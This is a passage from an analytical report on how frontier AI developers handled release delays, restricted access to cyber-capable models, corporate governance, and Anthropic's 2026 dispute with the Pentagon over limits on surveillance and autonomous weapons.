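Agreement on slowing down did not lead Anthropic to renew its promise to pause alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's share prospectus in October and concluded that Anthropic would give outside evaluators a place inside the company without waiting for other developers, but would slow its research only if the industry did. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic also set itself a deadline that month of 15 January 2027 for a policy framework on the pace of AI development.

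In a second essay on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed principles for legislation. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits of AI. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is a promise to stop even if other developers continue, but it depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe.

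In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the effects of advanced AI, called the essay a step in the right direction but too timid. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international agreement. Amodei and Lifland disagree less about whether racing is dangerous than about how long safety research will take and whether an early pause would persuade China to negotiate.

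### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic's founders always expected to need investors. They believed the company could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They therefore made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, as Inflection's founders later did with their company.

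Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, explains the resulting duty. Directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The law does not specify which should take priority. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to strike this balance, not people whom an Anthropic model might harm.

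Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the founders did not think this legal freedom was enough, so they added the Trust. The trustees can elect and remove a majority of the board. A shareholder who wants faster growth therefore can't simply vote in a board that agrees.

On 19 November Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Buyers got very little control, because a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose.

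Mowshowitz found that the founders can overrule the Trust if Anthropic's employees support them. He expects the Trust to become dominant only once enough founders have left, and considers it sound for corporate governance but not particularly focused on AI safety. For now, Anthropic's promises depend more on its seven founders than on the Trust or the stock market. This protects the mission from impatient investors, but offers little protection if the founders themselves decide that a promise has become too burdensome, and they were already in charge when Anthropic dropped the pause commitment.

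They still face financial pressure. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power and had $131 billion on hand before the sale. Even with all of the $81 billion, it would have only about a quarter of what it has agreed to spend, so most of the rest must come from future revenue or further fundraising. Organic growers in California faced a similar problem when they paid rents based on what intensive farming could earn. A long pause would cut Anthropic's income, but it would still have to pay many of its bills, whatever its shareholders thought.

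The prospectus also shows a direct conflict between Anthropic's business plan and its public position. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic told investors its plan centres on using AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. A month later, its chief executive, Amodei, who has told the public that doing this too quickly is dangerous, proposed a legal speed limit on it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A law that binds everyone would make the two positions compatible.

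Critics also objected to how the prospectus treats the dangers of AI. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that it pays little attention to the risks to everyone else. The focus on investors is partly due to securities law, which requires a prospectus to warn them about their own possible losses. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company.

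Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced in his second essay that Anthropic would hold back its next frontier model for six weeks while it strengthened its protections against unauthorised hacking. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news.

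The rise is some evidence that shareholders will tolerate a short delay, though they may have taken the delay as a sign that the new model was powerful. Anthropic delayed only the release, whereas its 2023 promise had also covered training. In April Mowshowitz had promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. A six-week delay and a higher share price do not meet that condition, but a much longer delay after January might.

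## Holding models back: GPT-2, the first Claude and Mythos

Anthropic's six-week delay in late 2026 continued a practice that OpenAI had begun in 2019. A developer finishes a model, decides that releasing it could do harm, and either delays the release or gives the model only to selected users. This usually costs more than publishing a safety framework, because the developer has already paid for the model and earns little from it while holding it back. If rivals then hold back their own models without another reason, that is good evidence of upward influence.

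### GPT-2: nine months in four stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any text a user typed. OpenAI had trained it on about eight million web pages to predict the next word, and its output often stayed coherent for several paragraphs, which was new. OpenAI published a small version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion. OpenAI feared people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam.

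OpenAI called the decision an experiment. It hoped that AI researchers would start discussing when to withhold their work before models became more dangerous. It published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile it watched for misuse and let outside researchers study the larger versions. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people rated the credibility of the full model's writing at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version, so withholding the full model after August protected very little. OpenAI said it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

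Others had built similar models by then. In August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The software company Salesforce published a slightly larger one in September.

A few people did follow OpenAI's example. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had copied GPT-2 and would publish his version. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI's staff and others, mainly because he did not want to undermine a habit of caution that might matter more later. The Allen Institute for AI initially shared Grover, a model that could write and detect fake news, only with other researchers, but later published it in full.

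Many AI researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated GPT-2's danger to attract publicity. They also complained that universities could not check its claims without the model, and few could afford to train their own. The lack of misuse after the full release in November supports the critics' view of GPT-2's danger. It is weaker evidence against OpenAI's main argument, which was that the habit of holding models back was worth starting.

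OpenAI changed its approach with GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2. In June 2020 it began selling access to the model, which it kept on its own computers. This let the company watch for misuse and cut off offenders, but also charge for every use. Customers had to join a waiting list until November 2021. OpenAI did not publish the weights of another large language model until August 2025.

Most leading American developers now also keep their best models on their own computers, but they would have had a commercial reason to do so even without GPT-2. Meta tried a more cautious form of publication in February 2023, giving the weights of LLaMA only to approved researchers. Somebody leaked them within about a week, and that July Meta published the next version for general use. The industry therefore adopted the profitable part of OpenAI's caution, but developers still rarely published models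 in stages.

### The first Claude: a delay that nobody could copy

By the spring of 2022, Anthropic had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, which it used for safety research but did not release to the public. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay from March 2023, Anthropic said it had wanted to be careful about demonstrating new abilities. The company said it had begun releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and other public systems was smaller. Dario Amodei has since said that he worried about starting a race.

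OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and analysts estimated that two months later it had 100 million monthly users. Anthropic released Claude more widely in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4. Claude never became as popular as ChatGPT among ordinary users, and Amodei has described the delay in releasing it as commercially expensive.

By holding back the first Claude, Anthropic may have postponed the chatbot race by about half a year, possibly less. *The Atlantic* reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's managers had hurried to release ChatGPT partly because they had heard that Anthropic was building a chatbot. If that is right, Claude helped start the race even though Anthropic was holding it back to avoid one.

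Google was also holding back a chatbot, LaMDA. It had announced the system in 2021 but let the public try only limited demonstrations, largely because it worried about false or offensive answers and the harm to its reputation. After ChatGPT appeared, Google declared an internal emergency and released its own chatbot, Bard, within four months.

Two of the three companies best placed to release a chatbot had therefore waited, and the wait ended for everyone when the third, OpenAI, released one. Anthropic hadn't announced that it was holding its model back, so customers and journalists could not ask OpenAI why it was less careful. A public promise to wait might have put some pressure on OpenAI, but it would also have told every rival that a working chatbot existed.

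### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind?

Anthropic went on to build more powerful models, and by 2024 people were arguing about whether it had promised not to. Several people who had spoken to its leaders in the early years, including an early investor, remembered being assured that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier. They understood this to mean that it would build models good enough for safety research and for earning money, but would not be the first to publicly demonstrate a new level of ability.

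The written evidence is weaker. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic said "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", but only to explain why it did not publish some of its research. A month later, the news site TechCrunch described a pitch to investors in which Anthropic planned a model ten times more capable than the best then available. Anthropic also predicted in the pitch that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch them, so an investor who read it had little reason to expect Anthropic to stay in second place.

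On 4 March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and said that its largest version, Opus, beat GPT-4 on most of the common tests. People who remembered the assurance accused the company of breaking it. Others replied that Anthropic had never published such a promise, and that a modest lead over a year-old model did not advance the frontier much, since OpenAI probably had something better in development.

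The recollections are similar enough that Anthropic's leaders probably gave people this impression. But nobody has produced a text that defines "meaningfully" or specifies how long the restraint would last, so outsiders could not hold the company to it. In any case, Anthropic has since gone well beyond any such limit. When it announced Mythos in April 2026, it reported higher scores on several programming tests than any earlier model.

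### The charge that careful developers speed up AI

Some critics think Anthropic's founders were accelerating AI even before they left OpenAI. Amodei led the research that produced GPT-2 and GPT-3. In January 2020 he and several future Anthropic colleagues published a paper on "scaling laws", which showed that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and parameters. From this, any other company could infer that spending more money would probably produce better models.

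The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, although some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually. He expected a lead over less careful developers to give OpenAI time to make its models safe. Critics object that OpenAI used up much of that time by publishing its results and selling access to the model, which encouraged others to follow.

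Anthropic then became another strong competitor. The critics argue that another frontier company makes the others more afraid of falling behind and brings more money and chips into the race. A reputation for caution may also attract engineers who would have refused to work for an ordinary AI company.

The usual reply is that others would have built the same systems anyway. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind all these models, in 2017, and by 2022 Google had trained very large language models. Computing power was also getting cheaper. On this view, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have careful people among those who build it.

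Hao answers that having the technology is different from betting a company on it. Hao says Google, Meta and the large Chinese companies did not commit enormous sums to language models until ChatGPT had shown that people wanted them. The charge is therefore fairly strong against OpenAI, whose early bet probably made the race start sooner. It is weaker against Anthropic as a separate company, because the race had already started when Claude went on sale.

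In 2026, Anthropic expected another company to take six to eighteen months to release a model with cyber abilities like those of Mythos. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after the Mythos announcement. The British government's AI Security Institute tested both models on a simulated attack on a company's network, which no AI had completed before Mythos. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two, a difference too small to rank them.

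OpenAI could not have trained such a model in two weeks, so this ability would have arrived that spring even if Anthropic had never built Mythos. But OpenAI had been competing with Anthropic for five years, and might have moved more slowly without that competition. The near-tie therefore supports the claim that others would have built the same systems, but only in the case of Mythos.

### Mythos: who got access

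Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make it generally available. In a few weeks of testing, the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Because criminals could use the same ability to break into software, Anthropic wanted the people who repair software to have the model first.

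Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, among them Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations.

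Holding Mythos back was partly a sacrifice, but it also benefited Anthropic. Participants would pay for the model once the free use ran out, and scarcity made it more desirable. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Anthropic also decided which companies could find their own flaws first, which gave it considerable power over firms that compete with one another.

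A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI objected to this kind of selection, writing in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams by checking their identity and purpose against published criteria. OpenAI had also dismissed Anthropic's limits as "fear-based marketing" before limiting its own cyber model, according to eWeek's *Google Reports First AI-Built Zero-Day Exploit as Cyber Model Fears Grow*. Critics had accused OpenAI of much the same kind of marketing when it held back GPT-2.

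Anthropic kept all of Mythos Preview from the public, including its ordinary programming and research skills. OpenAI instead released GPT-5.5 to everyone with safeguards against dangerous requests, and in May offered a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. A bank's software engineer could use GPT-5.5 for everyday programming, while the bank's security team would apply for GPT-5.5-Cyber to help test its defences.

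Google also reserves its strongest cyber tools for selected users. Its *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes the Fairwind Program, which is for chosen cloud customers, government agencies and security companies. Some of these partners get exclusive access to a specialised version of Gemini, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Google had already taken part in Anthropic's arrangement as a launch partner of Project Glasswing.

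By June, Anthropic had released two versions of its own. Claude Fable 5 gave the public abilities like those of Mythos, with strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 was limited to vetted partners. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the latest Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release such models once it had better safeguards, so it was not necessarily copying OpenAI. But it had kept this level of ability from the general public for only about two months.

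### Example or government orders?

On 5 February, before Mythos appeared, OpenAI started a pilot for vetted cyber defenders who needed more help than its public safeguards allowed (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Anthropic's example therefore cannot explain why OpenAI adopted vetted access, though it may have encouraged OpenAI to expand the programme in April. Both companies faced the same problem, which is that a request to find flaws in code looks much the same whether it comes from the code's owner or an attacker.

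The American government's role grew during the year. In late April, according to press reports, the White House urged Anthropic not to give Mythos to more organisations. In an executive order signed on 2 June, President Trump asked developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before a wider release and, according to Scientific American, to work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Both of the order's requests were voluntary, and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause saying that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

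Ten days later the government nevertheless ordered Anthropic to block access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said it had reviewed the method and found that it exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair legal process based on technical facts. It also warned that recalling a model over one narrow weakness would, if applied as a general rule, stop nearly all new releases.

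On 26 June OpenAI limited access to its next model, GPT-5.6, to about 20 government-approved companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but on less strict terms. OpenAI said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", and it released the model broadly on 9 July. This was the closest OpenAI came to what Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview, and it did so because officials asked.

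The government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to report security risks and to work with officials on how it releases current and future models. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a White House official denied that OpenAI had needed permission to release GPT-5.6. The government had shown that it could stop a release within hours, but it had not given developers a rule for when it would do so.

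Government pressure therefore explains the strictest limits outside Anthropic, but the milder practice of vetting security users began without it and continued after the June restrictions ended. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI prepared to release its Astra model widely but to limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first. OpenAI's own framework already treated those abilities as critical, so OpenAI had its own reason to be careful.

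Anthropic may still have influenced its rivals through the government. Mythos helped start the debate in Washington that led to the executive order, and officials then pressed OpenAI to restrict a model that it wanted to release. If so, Anthropic did more to spread the precaution by its warning than by its example. But Anthropic did not control the result, and within weeks it faced the harshest restrictions of any company.

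### The cryptography findings

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI both posted a joint statement about a discovery made while testing unreleased models. Each company's models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the American government, consulted it about what to disclose, and are withholding their methods.

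The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not have these weaknesses. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to those standards over several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

Anthropic had been more open in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained how Mythos Preview had found better attacks on two cryptographic methods. Those attacks did not affect any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk. The December findings concern cryptography that people depend on now. A software company can often repair a flaw with one update, but replacing a cryptographic method means changing every system that uses it, which can take years.

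Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge the danger. A bank that does not know which methods are weak cannot easily decide which systems to replace first. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets before officials and the two companies tried to calm them.

The joint statement is only weak evidence that one developer influenced the other. Security researchers have long warned the people affected by a flaw before publishing it, and both companies were consulting the same government. Withholding a mathematical method is also a much smaller sacrifice than withholding a product. The companies also promised to strengthen the safeguards on their commercial models so that the models do not help anyone develop similar attacks. That could be a larger sacrifice, because the safeguards may also block legitimate cryptographers.

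Both companies say this kind of testing is justified because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. In their own case, two teams found weaknesses separately, which supports her argument but also suggests that secrecy will not last indefinitely. Another developer could make the same discovery, and the agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI would not require it to keep the method secret.

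## The Pentagon dispute of 2026: one developer holds a limit

AI developers also restrict what customers may do with their models. On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic gave up its pause commitment, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the company to drop its last two restrictions on military use of Claude, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut it off from all federal agencies and defence contractors.

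Anthropic therefore gave up one costly promise and kept another in the same week. A long pause could have stopped its whole business, whereas its main Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. The agreement brought in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, which was then running at about $14 billion a year, but the government's retaliation put far more of that revenue at risk.

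### From banning military work to competing for it

Two years earlier, several developers had much broader restrictions. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed the phrase but kept a ban on developing weapons. In December 2024, it began working with the defence technology company Anduril on protection against drones. Meta had made an exception to its own ban a month earlier to let American agencies and their contractors use its Llama models. Google dropped its exclusions for weapons and surveillance in February 2025. By then, DeepMind's 2014 condition against military work no longer had any effect.

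Anthropic moved in the same direction. In 2024 it let selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, and joined Palantir and Amazon in supplying it to defence and intelligence agencies. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. By July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

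Like Hassabis at Google, the companies mostly argued that democracies should lead in AI. They also wanted a large customer that their competitors were already pursuing. By 2026 the industry norm against military work had largely disappeared, and Anthropic was defending a small part of it.

### What the two limits covered

The Pentagon had wanted the remaining limits removed since autumn 2025, when it began discussing a new use of Claude on its internal AI platform. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the talks. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to give up the last two. Its terms already allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations.

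Amodei argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Until recently, analysts needed a long time to turn such records into a profile of one person. A model could do it for millions of people, and much of this might be legal.

Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly practical. He supported partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, and thought that even weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involvement might one day be vital to national defence. But he considered current models too unreliable to control such weapons, and offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them.

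Both limits therefore left much room for military work, which is one reason they did little to impress Anthropic's critics. The surveillance limit protected only Americans, and the weapons limit might be dropped once the reliability problem was solved. Some reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's safety index criticised the company's military work, and Scientific American asked whether a company founded to prevent an AI catastrophe could keep its ethical limits inside classified networks.

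Anthropic's evidence in court made that question harder to answer. The company cannot see what the military asks Claude and has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy there. If an officer used Claude to search through Americans' phone records, Anthropic might never find out. The limits depended on the Pentagon keeping its word, though a signed contract would at least have given officials inside the government a reason to object to violations.

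### The ultimatum

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts. At the meeting on 24 February he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept similar wording. If the company refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might get Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied that Claude was essential to it.

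Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as Defense up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and forbade military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. A company that made army boots and used Claude only in its accounts department would have had to give up either Claude or its military contracts.

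The government argued that a supplier should not have a say in military operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company for permission to make an exception to a limit. He also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argued that people accountable to voters should set the terms of war. It said a company may decline the government's business but can't become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

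This is a serious objection, because nobody elected Amodei. But a refusal to sell is a veto only if the buyer has no other supplier, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many others, none of which had raised such concerns. Amodei said his company had never objected to a particular military operation, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider. In an interview published by The Singju Post (2026), he also asked Congress to set limits of its own.

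### Two designations and two courts

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the Pentagon had designated it under two different laws. The company had to challenge each designation in a separate court, and it filed both cases on 9 March.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
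| Other measures at issue | Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors | None |
| First decision | 26 March: the judge blocks the measures | 8 April: the court leaves the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the government, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The written justification for the designation was a four-page memorandum by Michael. Anthropic showed that it could not reach, change or switch off a model once the military had installed it, and the government did not dispute this. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust the company.

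Lin doubted that officials really feared sabotage. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos.

Lin objected only to the much wider penalties. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, so her ruling did not protect the two limits. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. A week after the ruling, the government told the Washington court that the California decision concerned a separate action under a different law, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

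The appeals court in Washington had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer replied that the government could stop buying Claude without damaging the company's reputation, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported.

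Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao ruled for the government on 25 September. They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Both courts' decisions can stand for now, so the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems but cannot enforce the much broader ban of 27 February.

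On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad intentions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed smaller panels that sided with the president's administration in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

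### What OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline. It said it had the same two limits as Anthropic and a third, against using AI for high-stakes automated decisions about people, such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes parts of the contract, so readers can compare the terms.

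| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Two uses are forbidden even if they are lawful | The military may use the system for all lawful purposes |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
| Autonomous weapons | No use in fully autonomous weapons | No independent control of such weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
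| Means of enforcement | The contract | The contract, OpenAI's own filters and its security-cleared staff |

The weapons terms differ most. If the Pentagon decided that a certain kind of drone could attack without a person's approval, and no law forbade it, Anthropic's limit would still rule out using Claude to control the drone, but OpenAI's limit would no longer apply. OpenAI says a policy change can't lift its limit because its contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed. The published wording gives the date of the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons but does not cover what happens if the Pentagon replaces it.

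OpenAI also argued that its limits were easier to enforce than Anthropic's. It runs its models in the cloud, where it can update the filters that look for forbidden uses. It does not install them on weapons or other devices, which it says would be necessary for fully autonomous weapons. This is an advantage over a contract whose supplier can't see what the customer does. But a weapon with a working data link could take orders from a distant computer, so running models in the cloud does not rule out their use in autonomous weapons. The public also cannot check classified work, a complaint that *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* makes in its subtitle, "You're Going to Have to Trust Us".

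OpenAI's surveillance terms changed after three days. The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information but tied the ban to existing law, which Amodei had just described as inadequate. On 2 March OpenAI announced an addition that covered commercially purchased data, the example Amodei had used. It also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" in the addition still leave room for surveillance that officials describe as incidental.

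Sam Altman admitted that the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's protections "safety theater". He later apologised for the memo's tone.

xAI had already given the Pentagon what it wanted. Press reports that same week said it had accepted "all lawful use" of its Grok models on classified systems, and described no exceptions like Anthropic's. Google's Gemini had been on the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform since December. In late April, according to press reports, Google also agreed to classified use for any lawful purpose. Its contract reportedly stated that the system was not intended for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without suitable human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations.

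### Employees, customers and revenue

Some employees of these rivals wanted their companies to support Anthropic. More than 100 Google workers wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for similar limits on Gemini, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a joint open letter, and OpenAI's head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over its deal. Employees of both companies, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief for Anthropic in the Washington appeal.

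Anthropic's other supporters in that court included 149 former judges, retired military leaders, civil liberties groups and Catholic theologians. AFPI says its brief was the only one from an outside group that supported the government. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that Leon Panetta, a former head of the CIA, was among those who backed a rehearing in October.

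Technology trade associations also supported Anthropic, mainly because their members sell to the government and feared the same treatment. CCIA, an association of computer and communications companies, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widened what counts as a supply-chain risk. Their support defended contractors' rights but did not commit any company to Anthropic's limits.

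Anthropic told the California court that more than 100 business customers had contacted it with worries about the government's measures. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared that if the full ban took effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026.

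The March injunction prevented most of that, so the forecast does not measure the dispute's actual cost. Anthropic's record share sale in November shows that the dispute did not cripple it. A smaller company that could not afford two lawsuits, or that made most of its sales in defence, might not have survived long enough to win the injunction.

Customers rewarded Anthropic, at least briefly. Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States the day after the government's announcement. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that American removals of the ChatGPT app that day were almost four times the previous day's number. Few people had chosen a chatbot for its safety record before, but the dispute raised a simple moral question that they could understand without knowing anything about safety frameworks. Still, ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, and one day's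 removals are weak evidence of how many people stayed away.

### Did rivals replace the limit or spread it?

On one reading, the dispute shows how little a single developer can achieve by refusing. The Pentagon had another supplier for classified work within hours, and the September ruling let it keep excluding Anthropic. A limit on what the military does with AI works only if every company with a good enough model insists on it.

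OpenAI weakened Anthropic's bargaining position by signing when it did. It said it wanted to calm the conflict and had asked the government to offer every developer the same terms and to settle with Anthropic. It also told officials that they should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. These appeals were useful, but OpenAI would have put more pressure on the Pentagon by signing only if the government agreed to them.

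The other reading is that Anthropic led the public to expect such limits, so its rivals had to address them. OpenAI published contract terms that companies usually keep private and claimed they were stronger than Anthropic's. It then went back to the Pentagon for a clause on purchased data. Google's reported contract mentioned the same two uses. It is hard to see why a company selling to the military would have advertised what the military could not do if nobody had objected in public.

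Both readings are partly right, because rivals copied the subjects of Anthropic's limits but not its restraint. OpenAI may have had similar principles before the dispute, and said that several other developers shared them. But the purchased-data clause matches Amodei's public argument so closely, and came so soon after it, that Anthropic probably deserves some credit. This is a small upward influence on the second of the five tests. Anthropic turned down a Pentagon contract over its limits, which was expensive, and none of the three rivals is known to have done the same over either limit.

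The first reading better explains the outcome on autonomous weapons, where OpenAI and Google both accepted wording that lets the Pentagon decide how much human control is enough. The second better explains the outcome on surveillance, where OpenAI obtained a specific promise that it lacked on 27 February. That promise covers only OpenAI's models. A law against buying Americans' personal data without a warrant would apply whichever company's model the government used, and no developer would have to risk its business to defend the limit.

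## From company policy to law: California, New York, Illinois, the EU and Congress

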